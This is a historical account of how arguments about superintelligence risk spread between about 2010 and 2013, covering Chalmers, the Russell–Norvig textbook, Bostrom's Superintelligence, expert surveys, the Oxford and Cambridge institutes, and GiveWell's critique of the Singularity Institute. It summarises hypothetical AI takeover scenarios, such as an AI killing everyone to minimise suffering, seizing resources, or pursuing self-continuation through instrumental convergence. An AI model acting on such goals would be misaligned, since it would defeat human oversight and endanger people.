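Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, was the most careful academic treatment of the idea in these years. He had developed it for the 2009 Summit and also presented it in Oxford, at an event announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010). People had mostly discussed the subject outside universities, and he wanted to treat it more rigorously and bring it to philosophers and scientists.

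Chalmers's argument has three premises. The first is that AI will reach the human level within centuries. The second is that, if it does, AI somewhat above the human level will follow within decades. The third is that, if that happens, AI as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond mice will soon follow. Each premise makes an exception for anything that might prevent the development, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers set the argument out in steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

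The journal published 26 commentaries over several issues. In his 2012 reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors, as well as Shulman from the Institute. By his rough count, four articles wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Six of the eight AI researchers were in the first two groups. But the journal had solicited the commentaries, and some of these six, including Kurzweil and Goertzel, had long been enthusiasts, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

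Only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who pointed out that a series of improvements can go on for ever without passing a certain limit. If the first step adds one unit of intelligence, the next half a unit and the next a quarter, the total never passes two units. Chalmers answered that he had defined the steps so that each adds at least some fixed amount, so the total has no limit. This is correct, but it still has to be shown that each generation of machines could manage a step of that size, which McDermott also doubted.

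Shulman and Bostrom, who were on Chalmers's side, raised a more productive objection. Chalmers had argued that since blind evolution produced intelligence, human designers should be able to do so too. They replied that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it was easy. Chalmers agreed with much of this and gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, relying mainly on the possibility of copying the brain in a computer. An Institute researcher had helped to weaken an argument for the Institute's own position, which was the sort of open testing that Karnofsky had found missing.

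Few of the commentators discussed the danger. About twelve articles were mainly about whether AI or a singularity would come about, and others were about consciousness or whether a person could survive being copied into a machine. Only three, by Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy, were mainly about how to handle the danger. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that other problems deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, and that this would still leave millions to think about the environment.

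### Friendly AI in the standard textbook

Many more people had the chance to read about Friendly AI in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose third edition came out in 2009. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book. The Less Wrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes a passage from the first chapter in which Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a paper by Omohundro on the need to ensure that AI is friendly.

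They returned to the subject near the end of the book. After a paragraph or two each on risks such as unemployment and loss of accountability, they gave three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. They described three ways an AI could do great harm. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. It could have a badly chosen goal, such as minimising human suffering, which it could achieve by killing everyone. Or it could develop unintended behaviour as it learned, which they considered the most serious case.

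They summarised Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start and expect their designs to have flaws. They also warned that a fixed goal would not be enough, because circumstances and people's wishes change. But they added that an AI able to revise its own goal might notice that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill people because human brains are primitive compared with its own.

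One Less Wrong reader called Russell and Norvig's discussion of Friendly AI in their textbook the biggest boost to the idea's legitimacy they could think of. Muehlhauser later ranked it above the Institute's celebrity endorsements, and noted that Russell and Norvig had passed over machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field. Another reader objected that they had described the challenge as one of "mechanism design" with "checks and balances". These terms normally refer to arranging rules for many separate agents, and the reader did not think Yudkowsky had proposed anything of the kind. Someone else attributed the wording to the simplifications of an introductory textbook, but the reader who had objected replied that Russell and Norvig had already spent five pages explaining mechanism design.

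Textbook authors can cite an argument without accepting all of it or describing it correctly. The textbook also drew on sources other than Yudkowsky for the danger, quoting Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and mentioning a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Its authors might well have written about extinction without the Institute. But they would have been less likely to discuss Friendly AI by name if Yudkowsky had published only on his own website, and this is the best evidence that writing for an Oxford volume was worthwhile.

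### Who read and cited the work

Who cited the work is better evidence of how far it spread than the number of citations, because members of a small field can cite one another for years. Apart from the textbook, the signs of spread are modest. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter first in a list that continues with Goertzel, Bostrom, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Russell. Most of these people were already close to the subject. Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise relied heavily on Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Bostrom and Shulman.

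The overview in Eden and colleagues is a better test, because its four authors were surveying the whole subject from outside the Institute. They list about 40 works, from Hegel to Kurzweil. Chalmers's paper is among them, but they cite nothing by the Institute's staff except chapters in the book itself. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, for *Minds and Machines* and listed only two references, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a book of his own. Evidently, scholars could still take an interest in the singularity without reading much by the Institute. Chalmers was much harder to overlook, since he was already a leading philosopher and had published a long paper in a journal that invited replies.

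In MIRI's strategy for 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that its introductory papers had been highly useful because thousands of people read them after finding the website, and because staff sent them to dozens of personal contacts each month. He did not claim that journals and books had brought the Institute many readers. If his account is right, a clear essay on the website might have served much of the same purpose without peer review, though some contacts may have taken a paper more seriously because it was due to appear in a Springer book. MIRI decided not to invest much more in papers of this kind, partly because Bostrom was already writing a book on superintelligence.

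## University institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and the book Superintelligence

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Singularity Institute had no university affiliation and had to work to gain each academic contact. In 2012 Cambridge announced a centre similar to Oxford's, and the press covered it widely before it had any research to report. The two universities' reputations helped the warning about AI reach journalists, politicians and donors, but did much less to convince people who worked in AI.

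### How the Oxford institute came to work on AI

The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a wealthy technology writer, through the Oxford school now named after him. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, thought it most surprising that the institute started at all, since academic funders prefer subjects with prestige and a track record. Sandberg had worked there for many years and warned that his account was biased and incomplete.

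At first the institute had three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and its first large project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. It produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. But its members felt that to bring in funding they had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects. Someone at the institute complained online that private donors might hold those papers against them. Being part of a university gave the institute standing, but in these years it took up time that could have gone to AI.

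The institute began to focus more on AI around 2010. Bostrom had started a book about existential risk in general in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. A study group discussed the manuscript as he wrote it. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 to do technical work on AI safety.

It also held two Winter Intelligence conferences. The first, in January 2011, was its first conference specifically on AI, and an early version of the manuscript circulated among the participants. Hassabis spoke there for the newly founded DeepMind. Karnofsky and Tallinn noted that Looks, the Google developer, made his remark about Yudkowsky there too. Thirty-five people answered a questionnaire at the conference, a response rate of 41%, so about 85 must have had the chance to answer. The Singularity Summit usually drew more than ten times as many people.

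The second conference, in December 2012, ran alongside an annual meeting of researchers who were trying to build AGI. Only seven of the 111 people at the joint event came solely for the part about risks and impacts. The Oxford institute had therefore reached many people who might build the technology, which the Summit had seldom done. These people were unusual within AI, however, because most researchers at the time worked on narrower problems and did not consider AGI a practical goal. In September 2013 the institute hosted a broader conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Russell, the textbook author, gave the keynote.

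### Asking the experts

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised several of these conferences, used them to find respondents for a survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results, which Bostrom had already used in his book. They asked respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "AGI", which might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp.

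Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They then estimated how soon superintelligence would follow. Finally, they assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The questionnaire defined "extremely bad" as an existential catastrophe.

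| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
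| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The last column gives averages and the two before it give medians. Across all groups, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates exclude respondents who answered "never", who were 4% of the sample on the 50% question and 16.5% on the 90% question.

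The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the survey had relied too heavily on people from "weird futurist conferences", and 115 of the 170 replies did come from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. This made only a modest difference to the estimates of timing, since the most cited researchers gave a median ten years later than the whole sample. It mattered more for the estimates of danger. The AGI group gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance on average, while the most cited researchers gave it 8% and put 60% on a good outcome. The often-repeated figure of about one in three for a bad outcome therefore mostly reflects the conference-goers' views. However, not all of the conference-goers were enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom described the 2011 group as often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy, and it was about as worried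 as the AGI group.

People who thought the subject foolish may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for bias from missing replies, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed them by personal email. Three then answered, and their answers gave no sign that the missing experts expected AI to arrive later, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

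Two older polls that they reprinted show how much the results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 people thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". That is a harder test than doing most jobs, but the answers still differ strikingly from those in the 2012–13 survey. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half considered the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Some experts were evidently worried decades before any of these organisations existed, so outreach cannot explain all the concern in the 2012–13 survey.

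### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Its central argument largely follows the Singularity Institute's, but Bostrom named two of the steps. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would still want some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. If machine intelligence also rose quickly past the human level, the first superintelligence might bring about a future without people. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem, and argued that someone had to solve it before such a machine existed.

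In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) thought the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life. Bostrom also went further than the earlier papers in comparing kinds of system, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and in discussing races between countries and the effects on the economy.

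Sympathetic academics welcomed *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature, including *Singularity Hypotheses*. He joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the following year. The institute also published praise from Russell, Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark. Rees's support was unsurprising, since he had written the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Russell's praise was more useful to Bostrom, because computer scientists who dismissed philosophers and self-taught theorists would find it hard to dismiss Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook.

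The best-known endorsements came from businessmen. Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla, recommended Superintelligence on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." Bill Gates of Microsoft also recommended it, and said in a talk in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem. Karnofsky had looked for public statements like these from the Singularity Institute's own famous supporters, without success.

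### Sales, critics and changed minds

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the national assessment of British universities' research, makes the fullest claim for the book's influence. It reports sales of more than 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. It also states that the book reached over seven million people, but this appears to be the combined viewing figures for a talk by Bostrom, which had 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched more than once, and many will not have read the book.

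The book also appeared at a good time. Khatchadourian suggested that it provoked a strong response perhaps because AI had recently made striking advances. He wrote that Stephen Hawking had echoed its warning, but Hawking published his own warning with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014, before the book came out. The public debate had therefore already begun, although Bostrom's ideas may have reached the four men earlier through drafts and conferences.

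Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Lanier told Khatchadourian that the subject was really religion, and that people were inventing an end of days to cope with being human. His remark is about why people believe the argument, and doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The Mars comparison is a serious objection to spending money on the problem too early, but only if the technology is far away and a solution can be found quickly.

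In 2016 Etzioni tried to answer Bostrom with his own survey. He asked fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, of the 80 people who replied, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

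In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had never asked the experts about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in his own survey, and more than half of the most cited researchers who answered gave a bad or extremely bad outcome at least a 15% chance. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey even though he was thoroughly worried. The book also didn't depend on early dates, since Bostrom thought the experts he surveyed had put too little weight on late ones. Dafoe and Russell were right on all these points. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still disagreed about many details.

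A more substantial criticism came from Bostrom's own institute. Drexler, who worked there from 2011, argued in a 2019 report that a collection of specialised services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, with little need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. His argument weakens the case that progress in AI naturally leads to a superintelligent agent. The danger remains, however, because someone may still build such an agent if it is more useful or convenient.

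Oxford cited dozens of people who had said publicly that the book changed their minds. One reader wrote that it made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. This shows that the book could persuade people, but Oxford did not report how many of these readers later changed careers or gave money.

The book's most important reader by far was Karnofsky, who had doubted the Singularity Institute. In September 2016 he named *Superintelligence* among the things that had convinced him that AI risk was important. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which committed almost $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020. He had known the basic argument for years, so the book apparently added something that the Institute's essays and interviews had not. But it was one of several influences on him, so it can't be credited with the whole sum.

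### Cambridge and the "Terminator" headlines

Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that he knew of only two to five research groups that took AI safety seriously. He then co-founded another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Muehlhauser told Less Wrong readers about the plan for the centre in April 2012, but it attracted little notice until the university publicised it on 25 November.

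The resulting coverage was extensive, although the centre did not yet exist. Hui's Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), treated the subject fairly soberly, calling the centre "proposed" and quoting Price's view that intelligence would probably escape "from the constraints of biology" in this century or the next. Other outlets were less restrained. SiliconANGLE used the film in its headline, *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012), and The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) told readers that the researchers would study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected more examples, including "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", and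 noted that the pictures were always of robot heads with red eyes.

These stories distorted the plan. The founders meant to study several dangers, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but many readers would have learned only about AI. The University of Cambridge was partly responsible, because its announcement discussed Good's idea of an ultra-intelligent machine before it introduced the centre. The university then put AI last on the list of dangers, though, after the word "even".

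The robots were a worse distortion because they replaced the argument with the film rebellion, which the Singularity Institute had carefully distinguished from it. Readers who know only the film version can reject it because computers do not hate anyone, and they may never learn that the actual argument does not depend on hatred. Two years later, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) still had to explain that nobody was worried about a machine suddenly "waking up" and wanting to kill people.

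People who worked on the technology were the most likely to be put off. In *Robot uprising risk to be studied*, Waibel (2012) relayed the BBC's version of the story on the robotics website Robohub, under a picture of a Terminator. Etzioni and Russell, who agreed about little else, both thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Sandberg recalled that the Oxford institute often worried about too much publicity, which took up time and could set off a series of misunderstandings.

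Even a short, silly story in a national newspaper showed many people that Cambridge professors took the subject seriously, and some of them probably went on to read something better. One Less Wrong reader had first heard of the centre only an hour before writing *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post that listed two days of coverage. Readers who wanted more than headlines would have found little, because the centre was not due to launch until 2013. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, did much of the work of setting it up and became its first executive director. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the national assessment, does not give a full staff list, but it names seven researchers besides Price and the economist Partha Dasgupta, the earliest of whom started in April 2015. For a long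 time the centre had no results of its own with which to correct the robot stories.

Once it had researchers, the centre could point to more concrete achievements. It helped to create a group of British parliamentarians concerned with future generations, whose coordinator said that the group would not exist without the centre's research. In 2018 it published a report with the Oxford institute on malicious uses of AI, such as computer attacks and propaganda. It also counted Dasgupta's work with the Vatican on climate change among its main achievements. The press had introduced the centre as a defence against robots, but some of its most visible work had little to do with superintelligent machines.

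### What the Oxford name could and could not do

In 2012 Muehlhauser defended having separate organisations in Oxford and California as a division of labour, in which Oxford could lend the subject credibility and the Singularity Institute was free to do unusual things. MIRI acted on this the following year when it reduced its own outreach. One of its reasons was that it could not match the "elite university prestige" of Oxford and Cambridge, and it cited the coverage of the Cambridge centre in November 2012 as an example. It did not mention that much of this coverage had been about killer robots.

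Tallinn's case fits the theory well. The Singularity Institute alerted him to the problem, and he then helped two eminent professors establish work on it at Cambridge. The Oxford institute's access to government also supports the theory. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and he and several colleagues gave evidence to the British parliament. After hearing from Bostrom in 2017, a House of Lords committee recommended that applicants for AI research grants should show awareness of how others might misuse their work. It also recommended funding more doctoral students in AI. The Oxford institute counted this as a success, although more doctoral students could just as easily speed up the technology.

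The roles of the Oxford institute and the Singularity Institute overlapped. In 2006 the Oxford institute helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias, which was unusual for philosophers at the time. The Singularity Institute sought credibility through academic papers, some of them written with Bostrom. Oxford's name was not enough to give its institute credibility with AI researchers. Sandberg wrote that because practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, members of the institute began to publish at AI conferences, where they had to do technical work that specialists would accept.

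The book's success brought the institute much more money. Up to 2016, it had received a little over £4 million, about 60% of it from Martin's school and about 20% each from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute grew to about 40 people. Its AI governance research group, which Dafoe had come from Yale to lead, became its largest team.

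But the university still controlled hiring and spending. Sandberg described a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, which is how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The governance group left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

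Sandberg blamed "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, an explanation that also shaped outside reports such as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. This is one side's account of a dispute, though Sandberg accepted some of the responsibility. He admitted that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university, and failed to organise itself properly as it grew. He listed among its achievements founding the systematic study of existential risk, starting AI governance as a field, and supplying many of the terms now used to discuss both. He also acknowledged that others had often done most of the work of building these fields.

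By the time the institute closed, Bostrom's reputation had suffered. In January 2023 he apologised for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the mid-1990s, in which he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He repudiated the email, but critics, including some effective altruists, objected that he had not plainly rejected the claim about intelligence. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Sandberg does not mention the episode in his history of the institute's last years. The hiring freeze had begun almost three years before the email became widely known, so the controversy did not start the institute's decline, though it may have made the institute harder to defend.

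## GiveWell's review and the decision to stop public outreach

Before *Superintelligence* helped change his mind, Karnofsky had spent about two years looking into the Singularity Institute on behalf of GiveWell's donors. In May 2012 he published an article advising donors not to give to it. The article is the most detailed outside assessment of any of these groups as an organisation. Within a year the Institute, by then called MIRI, had cut back its public outreach, partly for its own reasons. It resumed outreach ten years later with a different message.

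### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky first asked Murray and other staff to list everything the Institute was doing. Besides the "evangelism" and the fellowship, they described several projects that had little to do with AI. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts, the Persistent Problems Group, to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two popular books on rationality. A few researchers worked on theory, including the question of how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

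The staff had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky asked whether, in stockbrokers' terms, he should tell existing donors that the Institute was a "hold" or a "sell". He suggested that a team with rare insight into AGI should be able to develop something useful and harmless along the way, such as software for speech recognition or translation, which would bring in money and show outsiders that the team was capable. The staff disagreed. They attributed their short list of achievements to changes of direction, and gave the example of Flare, the cancelled programming language, which might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted the explanation but said he would wait to see the achievements.

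A defender of the Institute later complained that Karnofsky had picked an employee who knew little about its plans or finances, and that none of its leaders saw the notes before he published them. The first complaint may be fair, since Karnofsky described the financial figures as rough estimates. But the notes credit corrections to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, so the second looks wrong.

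### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky posted his 2012 article only on Less Wrong, because he believed everyone who would care about it would see it there. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were his own. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, but he had three main objections to the Institute's approach.

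First, he thought a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment before everything depended on it.

The second objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, leaving the user to decide whether to follow it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky pointed out that nearly all software can run as a tool, and he expected the same of AGI. Such a tool could help people design a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory unnecessary.

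His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised systems kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that work on Friendly AI became irrelevant. He concluded that the Institute's research would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build very powerful agents.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied that a tool has hidden dangers, and that building one safely would take the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. In the comments, a systems administrator made a similar point from experience, describing how he or she would write a program to answer some question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. This prediction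 has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents that do long tasks with little supervision.

Karnofsky had partly anticipated the point, however. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent for the sake of power would not use a theory of Friendly AI either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent such a release. This is a good reason not to rely on theory alone, but it is less persuasive against outreach, which might make fewer programmers reckless.

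### Objections to the organisation

The Institute wanted to raise awareness of the risk and had written an enormous amount. Karnofsky had read most of it without finding a clear answer to any of his three objections, and he counted this against the Institute's competence. He also thought that an organisation making such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well.

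He next criticised the Institute for what he called resistance to feedback. A company learns from its sales whether it is doing well, but a charity has to create such tests for itself. The Institute could have done so by trying to win over eminent critics or to produce an invention that others would pay for. Its 2011 plan and monthly updates were an improvement, but he found no clear measure in them that it was committing to be judged by. The targets were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

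Karnofsky particularly doubted that the Institute was as rational as it believed. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not prove that the essayist could play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, major prizes or accumulated wealth. He thought the unfounded confidence was already doing harm. When people rejected its arguments, the Institute tended to conclude that they reasoned badly instead of re-examining the arguments. In his view, it was also too inclined to hire and listen to people who already shared its assumptions.

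He could not see how the Institute's activities served its goals. It said that it wanted to build a Friendly AI or develop the theory for one, yet its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on Less Wrong posts, rationality training and popular books. In his view, these neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to build AI. If the real aim was to make people more rational so that they would later support the mission, he thought it was even more important to test whether the Institute's own views came from superior rationality.

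The last item was the 2009 theft of $118,803, or 22% of the Institute's budget that year. Karnofsky considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls and had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

He advised supporters to withhold their money, or to put it in an account reserved for reducing existential risk and wait for a better organisation. But he praised the staff's sincerity and the new leadership under Muehlhauser, and he offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

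### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser used less than a third of the allowance. He had read a draft of the article and told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly in writing. His main response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), appeared in July.

He agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which to his knowledge it had not tried very hard to get. He thought that its staff were more rational than most people but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were. He also thought that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation.

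Muehlhauser was blunter in the comments under Karnofsky's article, where he wrote that a donor database, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping were all straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers after becoming director, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always known he could not run the organisation, and that the others he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. He thought money had mattered because it kept the Institute going until it found Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser replied that many of the improvements had cost very little.

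Muehlhauser disclosed that two former employees had committed the theft. Earlier in 2012 the Institute had won court judgments, agreed between the parties, that required both to repay everything they took, but it had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It now had fewer bank accounts, which at least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board checked regularly. It still had no independent audit. California required one only for charities that raised $2 million a year, and Muehlhauser said that he first needed money for a bookkeeper. According to another comment, the board had expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to the next when nobody prosecutes them. The board deserves credit for reporting the theft, though that does not excuse the poor controls.

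Muehlhauser disagreed that the activities were a distraction. He argued that a team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of capable, altruistic people who cared about the problem, large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. The Institute had had neither until very recently, and to get them it had to start with movement building through Less Wrong, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit.

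This explains the order of the work, and the records of donors and recruits give it some support. But the argument could justify delay indefinitely, because an organisation can always use more money and people before it starts. One reader asked how donors could know they were not simply paying for more movement building that never led to progress. Muehlhauser also believed the Sequences and the novel had raised more awareness than a set of precise academic papers normally would, but he offered this only as his impression.

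He was least convincing on feedback. He said that commercial products would distract from the mission and that a 30-year forecast cannot provide quick results. Both are true, but outside recognition was evidently possible. He himself mentioned that the Oxford institute had won prizes and published many peer-reviewed papers while working on equally distant questions.

Karnofsky thanked him but was not persuaded. He thought a charity with a broad mission, such as reducing the risk from AI, has to meet a higher standard than one with a narrow task, because donors have fewer specific results to check. Much of their disagreement came from the fact that Karnofsky wanted to compare the Institute with every charity seeking donations, while Muehlhauser mainly compared it with others working on existential risk. A donor who has already decided to spend money on AI risk only needs to know which organisation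 is best, and in 2012 there were very few to choose from.

### The 2011 plan, one year on

In July 2012 Muehlhauser also went through the Institute's August 2011 plan in public and reported on each of its 20 goals.

| Goal | Position after nearly a year |
|---|---|
| Set out the open research problems | Partly done, with a series by Yudkowsky due from late August |
| Recruit researchers | Half a dozen associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers added |
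| Solve problems in Friendly AI theory | A long-term goal, with some progress on decision theory |
| Estimate the current risk from AI | Little done |
| Run the Summit | Done, but a European Summit fell through |
| Make use of Less Wrong | All five parts done |
| Publish academic work | Done "exceptionally well" |
| Build ties with related communities | Done |
| Expand the volunteer programme | Volunteers doing two to five times as much work |
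| Improve the website | New site built, but no videos or articles for other sites |
| Apply for grants | Postponed until the Institute was in better order |
| Reach out to the wider public | Little done, with the rationality books on hold |
| Improve contact with donors | Done |
| Help start a group to teach rationality | Done, with the launch of CFAR |
| Improve transparency and efficiency | Six of nine parts done |
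| Prepare orientation for staff and fellows | Under way |
| Secure lines of credit | Done |
| Earn more on reserves | Money moved to a savings account |
| Raise standards for staff | Work logs kept, but no job descriptions |
| Advertise for staff | Done |

Muehlhauser thought the Institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much effort into CFAR. Fundraising had been difficult, and one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders.

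The report was unusually candid, and it partly met Karnofsky's demand for accountability. But nearly every success it listed was an output, such as a paper, a website or a new recruit. The Institute had done least on the goals closest to its purpose, estimating the risk and solving problems in the theory. For example, in late September a reader was still asking whether Yudkowsky's series on open problems was coming, and in October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

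### Why MIRI cut its outreach

MIRI spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. It had already given up its two largest outreach programmes, since CFAR was running the rationality training and the Summit had been sold. It now decided to put much less effort into its remaining outreach and concentrate on mathematics.

MIRI said it stopped public outreach because the value of doing more was unclear, and because Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match, were increasing their own efforts. It still credited its earlier outreach with bringing its mission to thousands of people and greatly enlarging its networks. Conferences and blogs tend to reach the most interested people first, so each further event may reach fewer of them, though MIRI published no figures to show that this was happening. The decision was still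 a sensible guess, because people would keep reading Yudkowsky's essays and novel with little further effort from MIRI.

Karnofsky, who had complained that the Institute did too little research, probably deserves only part of the credit for the change. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that he had been fighting for a shift from movement building to research since he became director, six months before Karnofsky's article appeared, and that supporters were anxious to see that shift. The article had a more visible effect on how MIRI talked about its past. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, said in answer to questions that the old Institute had "definitely made some obvious mistakes", and referred readers to Karnofsky's critique. He added that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on the lessons.

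### The debate over whom to persuade

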